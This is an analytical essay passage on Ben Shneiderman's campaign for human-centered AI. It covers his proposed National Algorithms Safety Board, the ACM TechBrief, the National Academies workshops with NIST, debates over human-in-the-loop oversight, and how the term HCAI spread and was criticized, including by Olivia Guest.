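In November 2016, before the campaign for human-centered AI began, Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board in an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane, train and boat accidents in the United States. ACM SIGAI's *ML Safety by Design* (2018) quotes the article's central passage, which lists three kinds of independent oversight that governments and industries already used.

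The first is planning oversight, before anyone uses a system. In a radio interview, *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (Science Friday, 2017), Shneiderman compared it to a zoning board that reviews the plans for a house, followed by an inspector who certifies the finished building. The second is continuous monitoring by experts while the system is running. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), the slides for a London lecture, gives the Federal Reserve as an example. The third is retrospective analysis of disasters, which the NTSB does.

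Shneiderman wanted the board to have enough power to investigate failures, possibly with subpoenas, and to publish its reports so that others could criticize them. It would also need independence. Congress kept the NTSB separate from other government agencies, and funds it separately, because it often has to investigate their work. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and Shneiderman left open whether an algorithms board should be able to enforce its recommendations. When a caller asked about professional standards as an alternative to a regulatory commission, Shneiderman pointed out that the NTSB is not a regulator, though planning oversight comes closer to regulation.

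The proposal therefore combines a body that studies failures and publishes what it learns with one that could keep a product off the market. Few people would object to the first, and most of the political resistance would be to the second. Shneiderman acknowledged in the interview that accident investigators would face a practical problem, because there were no standards for how an algorithm should log its activity and no tools for finding patterns in a billion lines of such a log. Algorithmic failures can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, since someone who loses a loan to a faulty algorithm may never find out that anything went wrong.

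By 2019, Shneiderman had become more flexible about who should do the work. At a policy workshop in Seattle that year, covered by GeekWire, he said the board might instead be a "SWAT team" of algorithm specialists who join other agencies' investigations. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that the Trump administration would accept more oversight of the technology industry and expected more from states and cities. Shneiderman regretted that the subject had made so little progress in Washington, D.C.

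In 2021, Shneiderman was the second author of a paper in Nature Machine Intelligence that proposed giving the private sector much of the work of making AI safe. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University led the team, whose members came from six countries. As UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021) describes the plan, companies would assess and audit their AI systems every year, much as they audit their accounts. Insurers would put pressure on companies through premiums, for instance by charging less to insure self-driving cars with documented safety records. Courts would clarify who is responsible for failures, and courts and agencies could later make the audits mandatory.

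In March 2023, Shneiderman returned to his proposal for a National Algorithms Safety Board with an op-ed in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), in Maryland Today, reprinted the opening. By then the board was one of several options, all posed as questions. The reprint also asks whether existing regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration could take on the task, whether accounting firms could audit algorithms, and whether insurers could guide software companies as they guide builders. Offering several options makes the proposal easier to adopt in part, but makes any such adoption harder to trace back to it. Ten years after the PNAS article, there is no sign that Congress has created the board.

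### The ACM TechBrief

A month before the op-ed, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, published a short policy paper on the same theme, with Shneiderman as lead author. ACM (2023) announced the paper, *Safer Algorithmic Systems*, on February 2 as one of the TechBriefs that its Technology Policy Council writes for policymakers and the public. The word "safer" is deliberate, since perfectly safe algorithmic systems are not possible, according to the brief.

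ACM makes three recommendations. Researchers should work on better development methods, testing, audit trails and monitoring. Organizations should build a safety culture, starting with their managers, hiring and training. Both governments and organizations need internal and independent oversight. ACM does not recommend a national board. A society with many members in industry could probably agree to a mix of internal and independent oversight more easily than to a new federal investigator.

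In an interview with VentureBeat, Shneiderman named civil aviation as the standard to aim for, because people generally accept that flying is safe even though it still carries risks. The effort spent on safety should grow with the danger, so an algorithm that makes hiring or medical decisions deserves much more than a lightweight application. "We want to avoid the Chernobyl of AI," Shneiderman said. The brief also recommends two practices from cybersecurity, "red teams" of experts who try to break a system and "bug bounties" for users who report serious errors. Shneiderman presented these measures as both ethical and good for business, because a company that neglects safety may not survive its first major failure.

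ACM's announcement shows that a major professional society publicly supported Shneiderman's agenda. The brief's effect on governments is much harder to establish. The European Union was already working on its AI Act and the White House had already issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so a later rule that resembles the brief may not have been influenced by it.

### The National Academies workshops

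Shneiderman's closest work with government came in the summer of 2024, when he and Mona Sloane, who studies technology and society at the University of Virginia, co-chaired four workshop sessions at the National Academies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, funded the sessions. NIST had recently issued its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. According to the preface of the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the committee had to find approaches that could go into a more detailed guidance document based on the framework. The National Academies listed human oversight of AI in real-world use among its areas of interest.

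The online sessions on June 11, 20 and 26 covered public participation, testing and oversight, and organizational culture. On July 2 the committee met in person with invited experts to discuss what they had heard. Shneiderman and Sloane moderated that day's opening panel, which the National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025) summarizes.

Both panelists wanted outsiders to check AI systems. Jill Crisman, of the UL Digital Safety Research Institute, called for an outside organization to certify the safety of AI tools. Her institute was also helping to build a public database of harm from AI, where people could report problems from their daily lives. This would help the loan applicant, but only if the applicant suspects that an algorithm was involved. Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted independent assessments before and during a system's use, with the results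 made public. He also wanted to prohibit systems that nobody can control after deployment.

At the end of that day, Shneiderman asked Elham Tabassi of NIST whether future guidance would cover more ways of testing, such as usability tests and trials with small and then larger groups of the public. Tabassi said that a NIST evaluation program already described some kinds of testing, and expressed interest in covering more kinds in later versions of the framework. This is the most direct exchange on record between Shneiderman and the agency that could act on his agenda, but Tabassi made no promise. The framework already mentioned independent outside oversight, so NIST did not get that idea from the workshops.

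The proceedings only record what participants said, and neither the National Academies nor the planning committee endorses them. The Academies state their own position in consensus reports, after peer review. *Charting a safer path for AI*, a University of Virginia article about a project by one of the university's own professors, makes the result sound firmer. It refers to the speakers' "findings" and reports a "consensus" that existing evaluation tools are inadequate. Sloane hoped that organizations would use the guidelines to write their own risk policies, even without federal regulation, but that kind of adoption hadn't happened yet.

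### Doubts about the human in the loop

Experts at the workshops also criticized an idea close to Shneiderman's own, the "human in the loop". This common AI safeguard has a person take part in the system's decisions or supervise them. TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say* reported that many of the experts did not trust it. People overestimate how well they will respond when an AI system behaves oddly, and they become less attentive when a system usually works. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind asked whether people trust current systems more because the systems seem human.

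Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that companies must not use the human in the loop as a "fig leaf" that lets the designers of an AI tool escape accountability. According to the University of Virginia's account, she also called human supervision critical and asked for clearer guidance on when users should override the AI, since most of them are not AI experts and can see little of how it works.

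Shneiderman's case for human control partly answers this criticism, because a supervisor who can only click "approve" has little control. But better controls won't keep a bored supervisor alert. Independent oversight helps by adding people who look at the system at other times and have less reason to excuse it. Before release, a reviewer can check whether the supervisor will have enough time and information to disagree with the AI. Afterward, an auditor with access to the logs may notice a pattern that the supervisor, who sees one case at a time, may miss, such as having approved every recommendation for a month, including the bad ones.

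Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave a real example of continuous monitoring. The bureau wanted to learn about problems with banks' chatbots, but customers rarely used the word "chatbot" in their complaints. Staff searched the complaint database for "human" instead and found many people who were upset that they couldn't reach one. The bureau also applied existing law to lenders that could not explain their algorithms' credit decisions. It was an existing agency doing part of what Shneiderman had wanted from a new board, although nothing suggests that it got the idea from him.

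Speakers at the workshops gave examples of the weaknesses of oversight. Rotenberg recalled that after his center complained about Facebook, the Federal Trade Commission took eight years to enforce safety measures. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described students in an AI-based surgical training program who avoided mistakes because they feared the system would record them, not because they had learned more. The audit trails that Shneiderman recommends could have a similar effect on supervisors, who might start to focus on producing a good record.

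The participants also disagreed on how much human control is necessary. Ravi Parikh, a planning committee member from the University of Pennsylvania, questioned Rotenberg's call for humans to control AI at all times. Parikh thought autonomous systems could bring significant benefits if experts helped design them for a specific purpose. Airbags and pacemakers, which Shneiderman uses as examples, are systems of this kind, so Parikh may be closer to the two-dimensional framework than Rotenberg is on this point.

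### Bengio's keynote and catastrophic risk

The NTSB model works best for failures that people can survive and study. In the 2017 radio interview, Shneiderman gave airbags as an example. They save about 2,500 lives a year, but early designs also killed about 100 children and others each year until engineers improved them. Nobody would want to learn about a catastrophe that way, so planning oversight has to address the worst risks. This is the part of the proposal that most resembles regulation, and Shneiderman pressed for it less firmly in later versions.

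Bengio's keynote in July 2026 dealt with risks of this kind. In the summary that HCI International published, Shneiderman calls Bengio's goals of preventing harm and sharing AI's power and benefits "admirable" and "worth fighting for". He says Bengio "speaks from authority" as the most cited scientist in any discipline. He also expresses doubt about profit-driven leaders.

In most of the rest of the summary, Shneiderman reports Bengio's warnings that dangers are imminent and that safeguards are lagging. The warning about safeguards is based on two international reports that Bengio chaired. Shneiderman also relays the prediction that pure competition between companies and countries will probably lead to a "race to the bottom", and he describes the technical plan for Scientist AI. He is sympathetic to all of this and never disputes it, but he doesn't say how likely a catastrophe is or how soon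 it might come.

Almost anyone can share the goals. Even a person who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely can agree that AI must not cause intolerable harm. The summary is therefore good evidence that Shneiderman takes Bengio's concerns seriously, but weak evidence that he accepts the forecast. Bengio described the current evidence about AI systems as "often inconclusive, conflicting", and asked for better. Shneiderman promised the discussion group a description of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which would suit a fuller judgment of that evidence.

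Bengio and Shneiderman agree most clearly about what to do. Bengio called for both better policies and technical improvements, and Shneiderman has argued since 2016 that technical work needs independent institutions around it. Bengio closed by saying that "humanity has agency" and urging the audience to get involved. Shneiderman called the remark optimistic and used it in the headline.

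## Influence on research programs and on the term itself

"Human-centered AI" now appears in the names of university institutes, master's tracks and company research programs, and governments use close variants. Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of one meaning of the phrase, but he did not coin it. Several of these institutions adopted it before his first paper on the subject came out in 2020.

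### The phrase before 2020

Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, trace the term to a 1999 encyclopedia article. Several groups began using it or a similar one around 2017. Google started its People + AI Research initiative that year, and the team published guidelines for human-centered machine learning in 2019, according to Encyclopedia.pub's *Human-Centered Machine Learning*. In March 2018 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote a New York Times opinion piece on making AI that is good for people. Stanford founded its Institute for Human-Centered AI the same year, with Li as co-director, and opened it in 2019. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech and the human factors researcher Wei Xu each published a definition in 2019, and a European Commission expert group called for "human-centric" AI.

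Schmager and colleagues date Shneiderman's first use of the term "human-centered AI" to 2020, but it was already the title of his slides for a talk at Stanford in October 2019. Stanford's own institute for human-centered AI had been open for months by then.

The order of events matters most when judging influence on government policy. In 2021, *Maintaining Control Over AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, collected responses to an essay Shneiderman had published in the same magazine. One respondent wrote that efforts to develop AI policy "reflect Shneiderman's intuition", citing "human-centric" as a core goal of the G20's guidelines and of the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than 50 countries had endorsed them. But the OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, so "reflect" can only mean "agree with". The OECD's phrase was "human-centred values", which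 covered human rights, the rule of law and democratic values, a different subject from a user's control over a device such as a camera.

Shneiderman has a better claim to the ideas behind the phrase than to the phrase itself. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* compares the present with the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built machines for experts and a human-centered design movement grew up in response. It cites Shneiderman's work from 1987 in its account of how human-computer interaction developed. Some of the first people to use the new label were therefore probably drawing on a tradition he had helped build, though such influence is very hard to measure.

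### The Google Scholar counts

In the 2023 history of the discussion group, Shneiderman presented the rise in "Google Scholar citations" for HCAI as a sign of growing acceptance. The totals were 12 in 2017, 49 in 2019, 283 in 2020, 755 in 2021 and 1,524 in 2022.

These figures are most likely the number of publications per year in which Google Scholar found the phrase. They can't be citations of Shneiderman's own papers on HCAI, because there were none to cite in 2017. Shneiderman also remarked that many authors preferred related terms such as "human-centric" or "responsible", which suggests a search for particular words. The history doesn't give the search terms or a figure for 2018.

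The count grew almost sixfold in 2020, then by a factor of 2.7, then doubled. Shneiderman's first papers and the New York Times profile appeared in 2020, so they may have contributed to that year's jump, the largest of the three. But 2020 was also the first full year after the Stanford institute opened and the OECD adopted its principles, and some of that year's papers must have been written before Shneiderman's were available. AI research was also growing quickly, so almost any phrase containing "AI" would have become more common.

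A more informative test would be to run the same search for rival phrases, such as "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI", and check whether "human-centered AI" overtook them after 2020. Separating Shneiderman's influence from Stanford's would also require counting how many of the papers cite each of them, and checking whether Shneiderman's share is larger in HCI, where most of the talks took place, than in fields such as medicine or law. Shneiderman made neither comparison, and in the same history called HCAI "still a minority position".

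### Whose definition researchers use

Schmager and colleagues come closest to making the second comparison. On July 7, 2022, they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for papers with "human-centered AI" or a spelling variant in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 215 and excluded those that were purely technical or had little to do with AI. They read the remaining 109 and recorded whether each defined the term and whose definition it used.

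About two out of three did not define HCAI. Among the rest, Shneiderman's definition was the most widely used. In his definition, HCAI means "amplifying, augmenting, and enhancing" what people can do, with safe, trustworthy systems. The systems should also support people's confidence in their own abilities, encourage creativity, clarify responsibility and help people take part in social life.

Shneiderman was the most common single source of definitions, but only among about 36 papers, which also used definitions by at least eight other people or bodies. The review doesn't give the exact share that used his. Papers without a definition may still have picked up the term from Shneiderman, Stanford, or a call for papers.

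The definitions overlap a good deal, but some of them include things that Shneiderman has argued against:

| Source | What makes AI human-centered | Compared with Shneiderman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Xu (2019) | Ethical design, products people can understand and use, and technology that works more like human intelligence | Shneiderman does not want designers to model AI on people |
| Riedl (2019) | Systems that understand people, including their social norms, and help people understand them | Puts more of the understanding in the machine, where Shneiderman would add controls for the user |
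| European Commission expert group (2019) | A commitment to serve humanity and the common good | Compatible, but gives a purpose and no design method |
| Stanford institute (2021) | AI that augments people, meets society's needs and draws inspiration from human beings | Agrees on augmenting people, but not on imitating them |

Schmager and colleagues concluded that the literature they reviewed shared a core of augmentation (AI should support people, not make them redundant) and human control. These are Shneiderman's two main themes, which is some evidence of his influence, although his definition was already the most common in that literature.

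Other reviews divide the credit differently. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, credits Shneiderman and Xu with introducing the first systematic HCAI frameworks, and Xu's 2026 introduction to the field cites the same two. Xu is not a neutral judge of Xu's own contribution, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate Shneiderman's. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* lists Shneiderman as the only proponent of human-centered AI in its table of foundational frameworks, where the other two rows are for Licklider and Engelbart. The table omits Stanford, Riedl and Xu, probably because the review is organized around the choice between AI as a tool and AI as a teammate, and Shneiderman is the obvious advocate for tools.

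Some researchers who credit Shneiderman adopt only part of his position. Xu accepts the concern that "teaming" could weaken human control and insists that people keep the final authority. But Xu also describes AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, and builds a framework in which person and machine work together as two "cognitive agents".

The wider literature shows the same split. In *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?*, Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped research that explicitly uses the term "human-centered AI" or "human-centered machine learning", and found considerable ambiguity about what it means. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), the map has four clusters: explainable AI, approaches to designing and evaluating AI, ethical AI, and human teaming with AI. The last cluster is named after a metaphor that Shneiderman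 has argued against for years.

The US government's 2023 strategic plan for AI research contains a similar mix. Schmager and colleagues cite it for favoring human-centered design methods, which could please Shneiderman's supporters, but Xu cites it for its call to study human-AI collaboration, which could dismay them.

### Programs, courses and a Wikipedia article

In his 2023 history, Shneiderman also cites new courses, degree programs, research centers, corporate commitments and government actions as signs that HCAI was gaining strength. Many of these exist. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) lists master's tracks at Eindhoven and Delft, a program at Utrecht, a European teaching consortium and the Stanford institute. All of them use the phrase, but that alone does not show Shneiderman's influence, as the Stanford case makes clear.

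A Cambridge course also uses the name for older research on user control of machine learning. The University of Cambridge's *HCAI 2023 Reading Suggestions* (2023) include Capel and Brereton's map, a 2023 paper co-written by Pattie Maes that reports an experiment, and many papers on letting users inspect and correct machine learning systems, some from as early as 1999. Students on the course could learn a lot about human control of AI from research that was well established before the two-dimensional framework.

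IBM's definition of HCAI more strongly suggests Shneiderman's influence. In the 2022 definition, which Guest quotes, IBM researchers describe HCAI as a discipline for building systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities" and as an effort to preserve human control. The verbs, the emphasis on control and the abbreviation all match Shneiderman's. His influence is likely but unproven, because the passage doesn't name a source and "augment" has been in use since Engelbart.

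The clearest cases of direct use are individual studies that credit Shneiderman for their framework. A review by Schmager and colleagues describes several. Komischke (2021) applied Shneiderman's framework of control and automation to the design of two workplace productivity applications. Nagitta and colleagues (2022) used Shneiderman's recommendations to examine what government purchasing officers can do about AI. Vassilakopoulou and Pappas, who co-wrote the review, drew on Shneiderman in a study of how chatbots hand customers over to human agents. The Grand Challenges paper also counts as direct influence because Shneiderman initiated it, as HCI International reported. These uses are modest, and Komischke's study appeared at an HCI International conference, whose organizers already supported Shneiderman's campaign.

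In February 2022, Shneiderman posted an article on HCAI to Wikipedia and added a paragraph on it to the main article on artificial intelligence. An administrator removed both, with the comment "not really notable yet". Shneiderman concluded that there was still work to be done. The removal was consistent with Wikipedia's general standards, which call for substantial coverage by independent sources and discourage people from writing about their own work.

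By October 2026 Wikipedia had an article called "Human-centered AI". It describes the Stanford institute, groups at Chicago, Gothenburg and Oxford, IBM's research, a Kenyon College program launched in 2016 and an annual conference at Pepperdine University. One of its sources is *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (2025), a review by Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou. The article does not mention Shneiderman. The few volunteers who wrote it may have overlooked the field's most-cited author, but the omission shows that people can now explain the term without mentioning its best-known advocate.

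### Humans first, or human values first

Complaints about the term became more common as it spread. Three academics at Arizona State University, the University of Wollongong and Imperial College London made one of the friendliest in a 2021 response in Issues in Science and Technology. All three helped edit journals on technology and society, and one had founded a journal that published an early HCAI article by Shneiderman. They agreed with Shneiderman's vision of "humans first" but wanted to go further, to "human values first".

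The respondents meant this partly as an order of work, in which designers should first consider the role of users in the design process, then find and involve the other people a system affects, and only then turn to the technology. They called this a socio-technical approach because it treats people, institutions and the machine as one system. They added 26 pledges for designers, stakeholders and regulators. Designers promise, among other things, to give users ultimate control and a means of redress, and regulators are to introduce enforceable standards and consider people who have little or no voice.

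The reply identifies a real gap. In Shneiderman's examples, the person who needs control is usually the user, such as someone taking a photo with a digital camera. But a landlord who uses AI to screen tenants may have excellent controls, including a clear preview and an override button, while the applicant who gets turned down has none. Shneiderman's proposals for independent oversight would help the applicant, but his two-dimensional framework would not, because it has only one axis for human control and doesn't specify whose control it measures. The pledges are also weak because nobody has to keep them.

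Other critics have questioned what HCAI promises users. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) argues that talk of empowerment usually assumes people have already given up the choice to refuse AI, so any power they get comes from above. Shneiderman's goal of "supertools that give people superpowers" is open to this objection, since a control panel lets users adjust a system but not decide whether their employer should adopt it. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that HCAI should consider the political side of human life. In *Where is the human in human-centered AI?* (2023), Bingley, Curtis and colleagues raised the more practical concern that existing HCAI principles and practices may not shift attention from technology to people.

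### Guest's objection to the term

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, goes further than any of these critics. In an April 2026 article in the journal Behavioral Sciences, first released as a preprint in 2025, Guest argues that AI is necessarily centered on people, so the phrase "human-centered AI" distinguishes nothing. The preprint mentions Shneiderman only in a list of works to compare, so Guest is criticizing the field as a whole.

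Guest redefines AI as the relationship between people and any technology that appears to take over part of their mental work, however small. The test is whether a person would have had to do the thinking if the machine did not exist. An abacus meets this test, and so does an alarm clock, which replaced "knocker-uppers" such as Mary Smith, who woke London dockworkers. Guest deliberately keeps the definition broad to judge chatbots by the same questions as older machines, regardless of claims that the latest product is unprecedented.

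The second step is to ask what the relationship does to the person. Guest distinguishes three types, which can overlap:

| Type | Typical effect on people | Guest's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Neutral, skills unaffected | An alarm clock, or a calculator for an adult who can already add |
| Enhancement | Beneficial, often with new skills | An abacus, a camera |
| Displacement | Harmful, with lost skills and hidden labor | A calculator for a child who has not learned to add, a garment factory, a language model that writes essays |

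Hidden labor is central to the argument. An abacus obviously needs someone to move its beads. A chatbot's output seems to come from the machine, but it depends on programmers, people whose writing went into the training data, and poorly paid workers who refine the answers. Guest compares this to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess "automaton" with a human at its center, hidden from the audience inside the cabinet.

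Guest therefore asks anyone who claims to do human-centered AI to recognize displacement and act on it. Guest also asks them to accept that human values are not built into a system and that people have to keep fighting for those values. Finally, they should reject tests of "human-level" performance as meaningless and stop treating a match between a machine's behavior and a person's as evidence that the two work alike.

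Guest and Shneiderman agree about the camera for similar reasons. The photographer still has to frame the picture, and using a camera does not weaken anyone's eyesight. They disagree about generative AI. Shneiderman found ChatGPT impressive as a supertool, while Guest classifies language models for essay writing, image generators and companion chatbots as displacement and considers them harmful in every case.

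That blanket verdict is the weakest part of the argument because it conflicts with Guest's own method. The calculator example works because the same device is harmless for an adult and harmful for a child. A language model should be judged the same way. A student who hands in an essay the model wrote has skipped the practice, but an experienced writer who asks it to find holes in a finished draft has not. Guest also classifies the adult's calculator inconsistently, as replacement in one place and "likely enhancement" in another, so sorting products into these three types takes as much judgment as placing them on Shneiderman's chart.

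Guest also rates the output of all three kinds of generative AI as worse than a person's. That rating is already out of date for many kinds of writing, but the point about lost skills doesn't depend on it. If anything, a system that writes better essays gives students more reason not to learn to write them.

### What Shneiderman's definition can answer

Shneiderman's definition can be defended well against the charge that all AI is human-centered anyway, because involving people is different from serving them. To use Guest's example, a garment factory has a person at every sewing machine, but nobody would call a sweatshop worker-centered. Because the definition sets aims for a system, it can exclude systems such as a chatbot that poses as a person or a product whose makers never check how well people do with it.

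It also partly answers the complaint about looseness, because researchers can measure human performance, though they have to choose what to compare it with. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* reports that people working with AI tend to do better at creating content, but tend to do worse than the AI alone at making judgments and decisions. A diagnostic tool could therefore make doctors more accurate, as Shneiderman's definition requires, while doctors using it still make more errors than the tool would alone. The definition includes both better human performance and safe, reliable systems, but it doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

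The definition only partly addresses lost skills. It requires that people feel capable, but a student with a chatbot may feel very capable and write excellent essays, but lose that ability when the chatbot is gone. To detect this displacement, a study would have to test people again later without the tool, a requirement Shneiderman could easily add. Hidden labor is harder to address in a definition built around users, because the people who label a chatbot's training data may never use it and would gain nothing from better controls for its users.
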